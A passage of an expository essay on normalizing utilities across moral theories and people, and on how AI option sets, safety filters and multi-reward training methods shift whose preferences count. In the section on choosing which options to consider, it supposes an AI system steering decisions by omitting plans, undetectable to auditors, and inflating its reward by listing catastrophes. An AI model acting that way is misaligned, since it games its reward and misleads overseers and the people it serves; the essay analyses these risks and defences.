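Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord also want to replace the range. They prefer variance, the average squared distance of the options' values from their mean. Equalizing variances also equalizes standard deviations, which are their square roots, so a theory's weight becomes one divided by its standard deviation.

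In their main example against the range, a murderer is at Sophie's door, and she can save her family by lying. She has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory on which the value of a world must lie between that of ten billion lives of agony and that of ten billion happy lives. The other 1% goes to an absolutist theory on which every option is either permissible or absolutely wrong, and lying is wrong. If she equalizes the ranges over all possible options, a lie counts as much on the absolutist theory as the fall from the best to the worst possible world does on the utilitarian one. If a happy life is as good as a life of agony is bad, the utilitarian range is 20 billion lives, and a lie would have to save about 200 million people to be justified. Even if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001%, the lie would have to save more than 200.

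The range has this effect because it ignores how the options are spread between its ends. Suppose one theory puts half of 100 options at the top of its scale and half at the bottom, so its standard deviation is half its range. A second theory puts one option at the top, one at the bottom and 98 halfway between, so its standard deviation is only about 7% of its range. Equalizing the standard deviations makes the second theory's range about seven times as large as the first's, which gives its ordinary differences more weight.

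Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord also give two formal arguments. One starts from a theory that rates all options equally and so has no influence on any decision. They treat the values of the options as coordinates and measure another theory's influence by its distance from the nearest such uniform theory. With ordinary straight-line distance, the uniform theory nearest to values of 10, 6 and 0 rates all three options at 5⅓. This distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so giving theories equal influence means equalizing their variance. If distance is instead the largest gap on any single option, it equals half the range, and the same argument supports range normalization. They find straight-line distance more natural because it treats all directions alike, but they don't think this settles the matter.

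The other argument uses the idea of voting power. Suppose we don't yet know how a person's credence will be divided among theories, and we then add a tiny amount of credence to one theory. Variance normalization is the only method under which this improves the expected decision by the same amount for every theory, measured on that theory's own normalized scale. If we count only the chance of changing the decision, and not how much the change is worth, a different method equalizes influence, based on the average absolute difference between two options. So both arguments support variance normalization only after a further choice about what influence means, and Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord describe their conclusion as tentative.

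### Variance and the disastrous option

These arguments apply to people as well as theories, so we can test variance normalization on the example in which option d disrupts zero-one normalization. Options a, b and c are worth 10, 6 and 0 to Ann and 0, 3 and 5 to Ben. If each option counts equally, the standard deviations are about 4.1 for Ann and 2.1 for Ben. Ann's standard deviation is exactly twice Ben's, as her range was, so b wins.

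Adding d, worth −30 to Ann and 2 to Ben, raises Ann's standard deviation to about 15.7 and lowers Ben's to about 1.8. The ratio is now 8.7, above the threshold of 3, so c wins. The result still depends on the option set when utilities are normalized by standard deviation. It also depends on it in a new way, since d raises Ben's weight despite lying inside his range, because it is close to the middle of his scale.

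### How much each option counts

Counting each option equally creates a problem that the range avoids. Splitting an option into two equally good versions can change the mean and variance. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord illustrate this with two theories and four options:

| | A | B | C | D | Variance | Variance after splitting D in two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First theory | 18 | 16 | 6 | 0 | 54 | 59.2 |
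| Second theory | 10 | 4 | 4 | 22 | 54 | 66.2 |

The split reduces the second theory's weight relative to the first's, which can change the decision. If Sophie has 39% credence in the first theory and 61% in the second, D wins before the split by 13.42 to 13.12. After the split, A beats both versions of D. Sophie would choose differently merely because there are now two equivalent ways of doing D, such as pushing a switch to the left or to the right.

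MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord respond by using a measure that assigns each option a share of the whole set, with the shares adding up to 1. If D has a quarter of the measure, its two versions might get an eighth each. Both variances then stay at 54, and D still wins.

A measure also lets variance normalization handle many theories whose utilities have no upper limit. Suppose Ann values every extra year of life equally, and the measure assigns a share of one half to one extra year, a quarter to two, and so on. Her range is infinite, but her standard deviation is only about 1.4 years. But the result depends heavily on the measure. If each further year's share is 1% smaller than the last, her standard deviation is about 99.5 years, and her weight is about 70 times smaller.

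With a measure, planners have to decide how much of it to give d, as well as whether to include d at all. Suppose a, b and c share the rest equally. Then b wins if d has less than about 1.7% of the measure, and c wins if it has more. If Ann put d at −3,000 instead of −30, the threshold would be about 1 in 430,000. Taking d's share into account is an advantage over using the range, which makes c win in both cases, however rare the disaster. But two planners who disagree about whether d has 1% or 2% of the measure are no closer to a decision than two who disagree about whether to include it.

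Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord base the measure on the decision-maker's prior credences rather than her current ones. Current credences would change as she learns and acts, so she could choose an option knowing that she would regret it once the weights shifted. Gustafsson replies that it is implausible that the right choice now depends on a person's past priors, and he cites Pivato's objection that this measure has no independent justification. He also distinguishes splitting an option from adding a duplicate. If a second option just as good as D becomes available, it brings its own prior credence, so the two together have a larger share of the menu's measure than D had alone. When Sophie normalizes over the menu, this can still change the variances and the decision.

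Defenders of variance disagree about which menus should count. Any statistic calculated on a two-option menu reduces the choice to comparing credences, so it can give Sophie the same kind of cyclic choices as pairwise majority voting. To avoid this, and to let stakes vary between decisions, the 2020 article favours averaging over all the menus she might face. MacAskill and Ord's book with Bykvist, from the same year, leans towards using only the current menu, because Sophie can roughly survey the options in front of her but has little idea where they would rank among all possible options.

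The book accepts that dropping an unchosen option can then change the winner. It argues that tactical voting, a familiar problem with such rules, doesn't arise here because theories, unlike Ann, can't misreport their rankings. But whoever draws up the list of options can still influence the result. Sophie, for example, can describe her decision in a way that weakens the theory she would rather not follow.

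### From a random policy to a random dictator

Stuart Armstrong, who worked on these methods with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, instead favours mean-max normalization in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*. This method equalizes the distance between the best option and the average one. Armstrong applies it to policies, which are complete plans for what an agent will do. The average is what the agent could expect from a random policy, so the distance measures how much the agent can gain by choosing the best policy. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* adds that this is also what an agent ignorant of its own utility function would give up to learn it. Armstrong sees no clear reason why the worst outcome should matter, and worries that counting it invites extortion.

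Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reject mean-max because it can give different weights to two theories whose scales are mirror images. If one theory puts nine options at 1 and one at 0, its best option is 0.1 above the mean. If another puts one option at 1 and nine at 0, its best option is 0.9 above the mean. The first theory therefore gets nine times the weight of the second.

Mean-max is also sensitive to copies. With options a, b and c, the best option is 4.7 above the mean for Ann and 2.3 above it for Ben, so b wins. Listing a twice changes these distances to 3.5 and 3, and a wins. Armstrong notes that labels can matter too, because if a random policy means typing random letters, an option with a short name comes up more often than one with a long name. And if one option leads to twenty further choices and another to none, it is unclear whether to count the first as one option or twenty.

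Armstrong compares five statistics, including the variance, and finds that only the range is unaffected by copies. He also finds a second fault in variance. Suppose Sophie faces two decisions, and one moral theory concerns only the first while another concerns only the second. Before the second decision, she happens to notice whether a document's ink is blue or black. Her second choice can now depend on the ink, which gives her more policies to choose from, although every theory regards the colour as irrelevant. If the two colours are equally likely, each decision has two options, and every policy counts equally, the second theory's standard deviation is divided by √2, which raises its weight by 41%. Ranges and means don't change. Armstrong concludes that zero-one normalization, which he calls the "dumbest" of the methods, has the best formal properties.

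In *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019), Armstrong replaces the random policy with a random dictator, who picks one of the utility functions according to its probability and then maximises it. Each function's weight is one divided by the distance between its best result and the random dictator's expected result. For Ann and Ben, the random dictator picks a or c with equal probability, which gives an expected utility of 5 for Ann and 2.5 for Ben. Their distances from the best result are also 5 and 2.5. Adding d doesn't change the weights, because it is nobody's favourite.

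The next table shows the ratio of Ann's figure to Ben's under each method. As before, a wins below 4/3, c wins above 3, and b wins in between.

| What the method equalizes | a, b and c | With d added | With a listed twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst (range) | 2: b | 8: **c** | 2: b |
| Standard deviation | 2: b | 8.7: **c** | 1.9: b |
| Best minus mean | 2: b | 5.4: **c** | 1.2: **a** |
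| Best minus random dictator | 2: b | 2: b | 2: b |

The random dictator in the last row does not solve the problem. When two people have one favourite each and equal probabilities, it gives them the same relative weights as normalizing over the Pareto frontier, because Ann's lowest point on the frontier is Ben's favourite. Option f, which is worth −30 to Ann and 6 to Ben, therefore still makes c win. Option f is now Ben's favourite, so the random dictator would pick it half the time.

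With more than two functions or unequal probabilities, the method has its own fault, which Armstrong describes as the rich getting richer. Suppose Sophie has 90% credence in one theory and 10% in another, and each theory assigns 1 to its own best option and 0 to the other's. The random dictator's expected value is 0.9 on the first theory, which is 0.1 below the maximum, and 0.1 on the second, which is 0.9 below the maximum. The first theory's weight is therefore nine times the second's. Multiplying by the credences counts the same advantage again, so the first theory has 81 times as much influence as the second, although Sophie considers it only nine times as probable.

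## When the options are the actions an AI can take

In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong takes an agent's policies as its option set because they are what the agent controls. If the agent is an AI system acting for many people, that set depends on what the system can do, which plans its search finds and which its rules exclude. When the anchors come from the set, these facts also determine how much each person counts. A town's list of options also affects how much each resident counts, but residents can read that list, while an AI system may consider thousands of candidate plans that no person sees.

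### What the system can do and what it finds

The cases in this subsection and the next two are inferences from the arithmetic, not reports about deployed systems. Suppose an AI system chooses for Ann and Ben. Options a, b and c are again worth 10, 6 and 0 to Ann and 0, 3 and 5 to Ben, and d is worth −30 to Ann and 2 to Ben. A further option, k, is a disaster for Ben, worth −15 to him and 0 to Ann. The system normalizes each person's utilities over the options it has considered and picks the option with the highest total.

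| Options considered | Ann's range | Ben's range | Total for a | Total for b | Total for c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b and c | 10 | 5 | 1 | **1.2** | 1 |
| Also d | 40 | 5 | 1 | 1.5 | **1.75** |
| Also k | 10 | 20 | **1.75** | 1.5 | 1 |
| Also d and k | 40 | 20 | 1.75 | **1.8** | 1.75 |

An early version of the system can carry out only a, b and c, so it picks b. A more capable version discovers d and picks c instead, even though it would never carry out d, which is worse than b for both people. The upgrade leaves Ann 6 units of utility worse off, although neither the preferences nor the rule has changed. A still more capable version that also discovers k goes back to b. The designers therefore can't predict how an upgrade will affect the choice unless they know which extreme options it will add.

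Two equally capable systems with the same rule can also choose differently for the same people. If one system's search finds d and the other's finds k, the first picks c, Ben's favourite, and the second picks a, Ann's favourite.

The result can change even between runs of the same system. Suppose a system always considers a, b and c, then adds random plans that each have a 1% chance of being d. The option d appears about 10% of the time with 10 added plans, about 63% of the time with 100, and almost always with 1,000. The system therefore usually chooses b after a short search, because d is missing, and c after a long one, because d is included.

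A system that searches for good plans has little reason to look for the worst one, so the bottom of each person's scale is the worst plan for that person that the search happened to find.

### Filtering before or after normalizing

Suppose the system has found d but not k, and its designers add a safety filter that blocks d. If the filter deletes d before the system normalizes, Ann's range is 10 and b wins. If it deletes d afterwards, her range is 40 and c wins. Neither version lets the system carry out d, so a test that checks only for forbidden actions gives the same result for both.

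Filtering options before normalizing can remove information that the planner needs, even though it seems better here. In the kindergarten case, the life-saving cure scores higher than the extra toys only if the planner also considers the four options in which one of the healthy children dies. The planner therefore chooses the toys if a filter deletes those options first.

A filter may also detect harm to some people better than harm to others. Suppose the system has found both d and k, so that b wins without a filter. If a filter that runs first removes d but misses k, a wins, and if it removes k but misses d, c wins. The person whose disaster the filter misses is less safe and has less influence over ordinary choices.

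*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that researchers report what a safety constraint excludes, who defines it and whether it suppresses some populations more than others. If a system normalizes utilities over its own options, they would also need to report whether it applies the constraint before or after normalizing.

### Choosing which options to consider

The table also shows how a system could steer the result by choosing which plans to consider. It gets c if it considers d but not k, a if it considers k but not d, and b if it considers both or neither. People can do something similar by adding proposals to a menu, but others can see those proposals and respond. A system that training has biased towards Ben could get him c without misreporting anyone's preferences or breaking the rule. An auditor who checked the calculation would find no error, because the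 bias lies in which plans the system left out.

A system could learn to distort its list of options even if it favours nobody. Suppose its developers reward it for the normalized total of the option it picks. The best total is 1.2 if it considers only a, b and c, 1.75 if it adds d, and 1.8 if it adds k as well. If it considers a disaster worth −1,000 to each person, all three ordinary options score at least 1.99 out of a possible 2. The system would get more reward by adding catastrophes to the list than by finding better plans. Developers could prevent this by scoring the choice on a scale that the system cannot change.

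### The doomsday experiment

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, showed that an option nobody wants can change what a trained agent does. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a high reward. In their experiments, the rewards represented moral theories rather than people. A runaway trolley on a small grid heads towards X people, and the agent can do nothing or throw a switch to make the trolley hit one person instead. In the doomsday version, the agent can also harm a large number of people.

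| | Throw the switch | Do nothing | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian theory | −1 | −X | −300 |
| Deontological theory | −1 | 0 | −10 |

The agent used a form of variance normalization in which each theory's standard deviation reflected all the situations the agent met. Ecoffet and Lehman varied X from 1 to 10, along with the credence in each theory. When doomsday was available, the agent did nothing in many cases where it had previously thrown the switch, although both theories rank doomsday last.

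A simplified calculation with a single decision shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the theories have equal credence and we average their variances over all values of X from 1 to 10. Without doomsday, the agent throws the switch if X is above about 6.2. Adding doomsday raises the utilitarian standard deviation from about 2.6 to 140 and the deontological one from 0.5 to about 4.5. The agent would now throw the switch only if X were above 32, which never happens because X is at most 10. Dividing by the ranges instead, with doomsday included, gives a similar threshold of about 31.

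Ecoffet and Lehman also tested a method they call Nash voting, which doesn't normalize. Each theory gets a fixed budget of votes and its own neural network, which learns how to spend it. Adding the doomsday option didn't change the outcome. But when they offered the agent a compromise that was neither theory's favourite, Nash voting almost never chose it. Option b is such a compromise for Ann and Ben.

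Variance normalization has a further difficulty when an agent makes several decisions in a row, because its behaviour affects which situations it meets and therefore the weights. Ecoffet and Lehman construct a case with two equally credible theories that disagree about the first action. If the agent takes the second theory's favourite, the average variances become 1,252 for the first theory and 1,300 for the second. The first theory then has slightly more weight, so the agent should take its favourite instead. That reverses the weights, and the agent has to switch back. An agent that always takes the action with the higher total therefore never settles. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that an agent trained to choose each action half the time would settle.

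They also raise a concern, which they did not test, that under Nash voting a theory might gain by creating high-stakes situations for its rivals, which would use up the rivals' votes.

### How training methods scale several objectives

Developers of language models face a related problem when they train a model on several rewards at once. Most of these rewards represent objectives such as accuracy or brevity, so rescaling them doesn't directly reduce any person's influence. The methods for scaling them still show where engineers get their anchors.

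A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each one. It then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with above-average scores more likely. The sampled answers therefore serve as the anchor set.

Developers who use several rewards can add them and scale the sum, or scale each reward before adding. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on training a model to convert symbolic music into programs, gives a reason to scale each reward separately. If the rewards are added first, those with high variance can dominate, even when the developers gave the others substantial weight.

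In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches. In one experiment, they trained a small language model to use software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. They sampled four answers per question and averaged the results over five training runs. In another experiment, they trained a larger model on competition mathematics, with one reward for correct answers and another for staying within 4,000 tokens, the units of text a model processes.

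| | Rewards added first | Rewards scaled separately |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use: accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Tool use: correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME mathematics problems: accuracy | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| AIME mathematics problems: answers over the limit | 2.1% | 0.2% |

Separate scaling did better on all four measures. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that adding the rewards before scaling them can hide differences between answers. Suppose the model samples two answers and each reward is either 0 or 1. If one answer earns both rewards and the other earns neither, adding first gives the better answer a scaled score of 0.71. It gets the same score if the answers differ on only one reward. Separate scaling gives it 1.41 in the first case and 0.71 in the second.

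With two sampled answers, the same calculation gives equal weight to every reward that distinguishes between them, however large or small the difference. This is the majority vote that menu anchoring produces with two options. With more answers, each reward's weight depends on which answers the model sampled. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) therefore says that separate scaling still weights the rewards implicitly.

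Some methods use zero-one normalization itself. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a method for ranking recommendations, samples several lists for each request. For each objective, it sets the worst list's score to about 0 and the best list's to about 1. If all the lists score the same on an objective, that objective doesn't affect the ranking. The method combines the objectives with a weighted geometric mean, which makes it harder for a high score on one objective to make up for a low score on another. Using a geometric mean would not protect Ann from the effect of adding d. With equal weights, it ranks options by the product of their normalized utilities. Without d, b wins with 0.36, and a and c get roughly 0. With d, c wins by 0.75 to 0.54.

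Other methods take their anchors from past behaviour. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the minimum and maximum from recorded runs with similar priorities among the objectives. In *GraphAllocBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to allocate a simulated city's resources. They set the bottom of each objective's scale at 0 and the top at the highest reward in any run so far. They acknowledge that new records may make training less stable, but say that the agent eventually learns the best behaviour. When the agent finds a plan that does much better on one objective than any earlier plan, the top of that objective's scale rises, so the objective counts for less in every other comparison.

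The choice between filtering before or after scaling also arises in training. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) scales three rewards over the current batch of images and adds a veto against exploiting the rewards. Combining these steps requires deciding whether vetoed images still count towards the average and standard deviation used for scaling.

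There is some evidence that the choice of anchors makes little difference in ordinary training. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) compared scaling each reward by a range known in advance with scoring each answer against the rest of its batch. Averaged over five runs, the two methods produced similar trade-off curves for harmlessness against helpfulness and for humour against helpfulness. But the same priorities could still lead to different points on those curves. If a change of anchors shifted weight from helpfulness to humour, for example, the model could move along the curve while the curve stayed the same.

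### When the rewards stand for people

*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) uses rewards that represent groups of users with similar tastes. Some groups are harder to please, so their rewards tend to be lower. Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary GRPO doesn't account for this and favours the most common preferences. Their method compares each reward with the average and standard deviation of all the rewards that the same group has received during training.

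They tested it by having a language model predict which film a user would watch next:

| | Accuracy | Gap between best- and worst-served groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| Scaling each group within the current batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| Scaling each group by its history | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

Using each group's history raised accuracy but narrowed the gap only slightly. In a separate test, assigning users to groups at random removed the benefit. The model makes a separate prediction for each user, so the groups compete over what the shared model learns rather than over one option for everybody.

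*From Correctness to Preference* (2026) similarly compares a user's rewards with a baseline built from similar users' scores and the user's own history. A history is steadier than a single batch, but it still depends on what earlier versions of the model produced. If an early version often gave Ann's group answers they hated, the group's standard deviation could stay high for a long time, and the group's later preferences would count for less. This is again an inference from the formula.

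The sampled answers can have a lasting effect even when no history is stored. Suppose developers train a model to give Ann and Ben one shared answer, and scale both rewards over each group of samples. If a, b, c and d are equally common at first, c gets the highest score, so training favours c most and makes a and d rarer. Once the samples contain only b and c, Ann's scaled preference for b cancels Ben's for c, whatever the proportions, and training no longer favours either answer. The model keeps the bias towards c that it acquired while still producing d.

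Training on comparisons instead of numerical rewards doesn't remove the dependence on the option set. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), common practice in preference training is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule in which each person gives an option one point for every alternative they rank below it. When the options are a, b and c, each gets 2 points. Adding d raises b and c to 4 points each but a to only 3, because Ben prefers d to a.

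*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) applies voting rules to every policy an AI system can follow. It scales each person's rewards so that the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 1. The voting rules then use only each person's ranking of the policies, where a policy's rank is the share of all possible policies that the person finds worse.

Alamdari and colleagues tested these rules in a simulation where a system monitors five warehouses but can check only one at a time. In one version, each of five people cares about a different warehouse, and their penalties for incidents are on different scales. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well. The index was 0.44 when the system maximized the sum of the unscaled rewards, and 0.02 under both their version of the Borda count and a rule that maximizes the lowest rank.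 Across the simulations, the system that maximized the unscaled sum reached a high total by almost ignoring one person. This is evidence against adding up unscaled rewards, but the experiment did not include a sum of normalized rewards.

Ranks over all policies also change when the system gains options. Suppose the system makes one decision and its policies are all the lotteries over its options. With options a, b and c, the Borda rule of Alamdari and colleagues picks b. If we add d, the rule picks a lottery with about a 64% chance of b and a 36% chance of c. Adding d still helps Ben, but less than under zero-one normalization.

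### Keeping the weights out of the system's hands

Designers could fix the anchors before the system starts to search. Later discoveries such as d then leave the weights unchanged, and it doesn't matter when the filter runs. The system also can't raise its score by thinking of catastrophes. But the designers still have to choose the initial list of options, and a list made for one model may omit much of what its successor can do. Updating the list with every release can again change who gets their way, while never updating it may let an option far outside the old ranges outweigh everything else. The designers also need to know the ranges in advance. *Which Preferences to Train On?* avoids this requirement by scoring answers against their batch.

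Taking the anchors from the Pareto frontier would exclude d without requiring a list of disasters. Ecoffet and Lehman consider a simpler version, in which the agent deletes dominated options before computing the variances. They point out that this stops working if a third theory, even one with small credence, favours doomsday. The same can happen with people. Suppose Finn likes d best and is indifferent among a, b and c. Option d is then on the frontier, Ann's range is 40, and the totals are 1.5 for b, 1.75 for c and 1.4 for d. Finn's preference for d makes c win instead of b, even though d itself loses.

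The frontier method has a further problem when the search is incomplete. If the system has found only a and d, both are on the frontier, because Ben prefers d to a. The system can't discard d until it finds an option both people prefer, such as b. A small error in estimating Ben's preferences could also put d on the frontier and make c win, if Ben liked d almost as much as c.

Ecoffet and Lehman also mention computing the variances only over actions the agent actually takes, but leave this for future work. There would then be no variation to measure in a situation where the agent always takes the same action.

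People could also approve a reference set. It could include ordinary options and a comparably bad outcome for each person, which would directly address the imbalance between d and k. But Ann gains influence if the set leaves out d, and Ben gains influence if it leaves out k, so approving the set is partly a vote on the decisions that follow. People would also need to draw up the set themselves, because a system that proposes and describes the outcomes could steer the weights. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* suggests that, where the stakes are high, both the aggregation rule and the safety boundary may need participatory or institutional justification. The same reasoning would apply to the reference set.

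Finally, designers could set the weights directly, for example at 1/10 for Ann and 1/5 for Ben, so that new plans and filters would not change them. Harsanyi's theorem allows any such weights, but the designers would have to justify the numbers on other grounds. They would also have to keep the units of utility fixed. If they retrain the model that estimates Ann's utilities and its estimates double, a weight of 1/10 gives her twice as much influence as before.

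Fixed weights may also fail to produce the intended priorities during training. In the mathematics experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5. On the AIME problems, the share of answers over the length limit changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. It rose clearly only when the weight fell to 0.25. They attribute this to short answers being much easier for a model to learn than correct ones.

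Rewarding short answers only when they were also correct worked better. With separate scaling, accuracy on the AIME problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Applied to people, this conditional reward would count Ben's satisfaction only once Ann's had reached some threshold, so it would no longer treat them equally. But a model trained with equal weights may learn to serve Ben first if he is easier to please than Ann.
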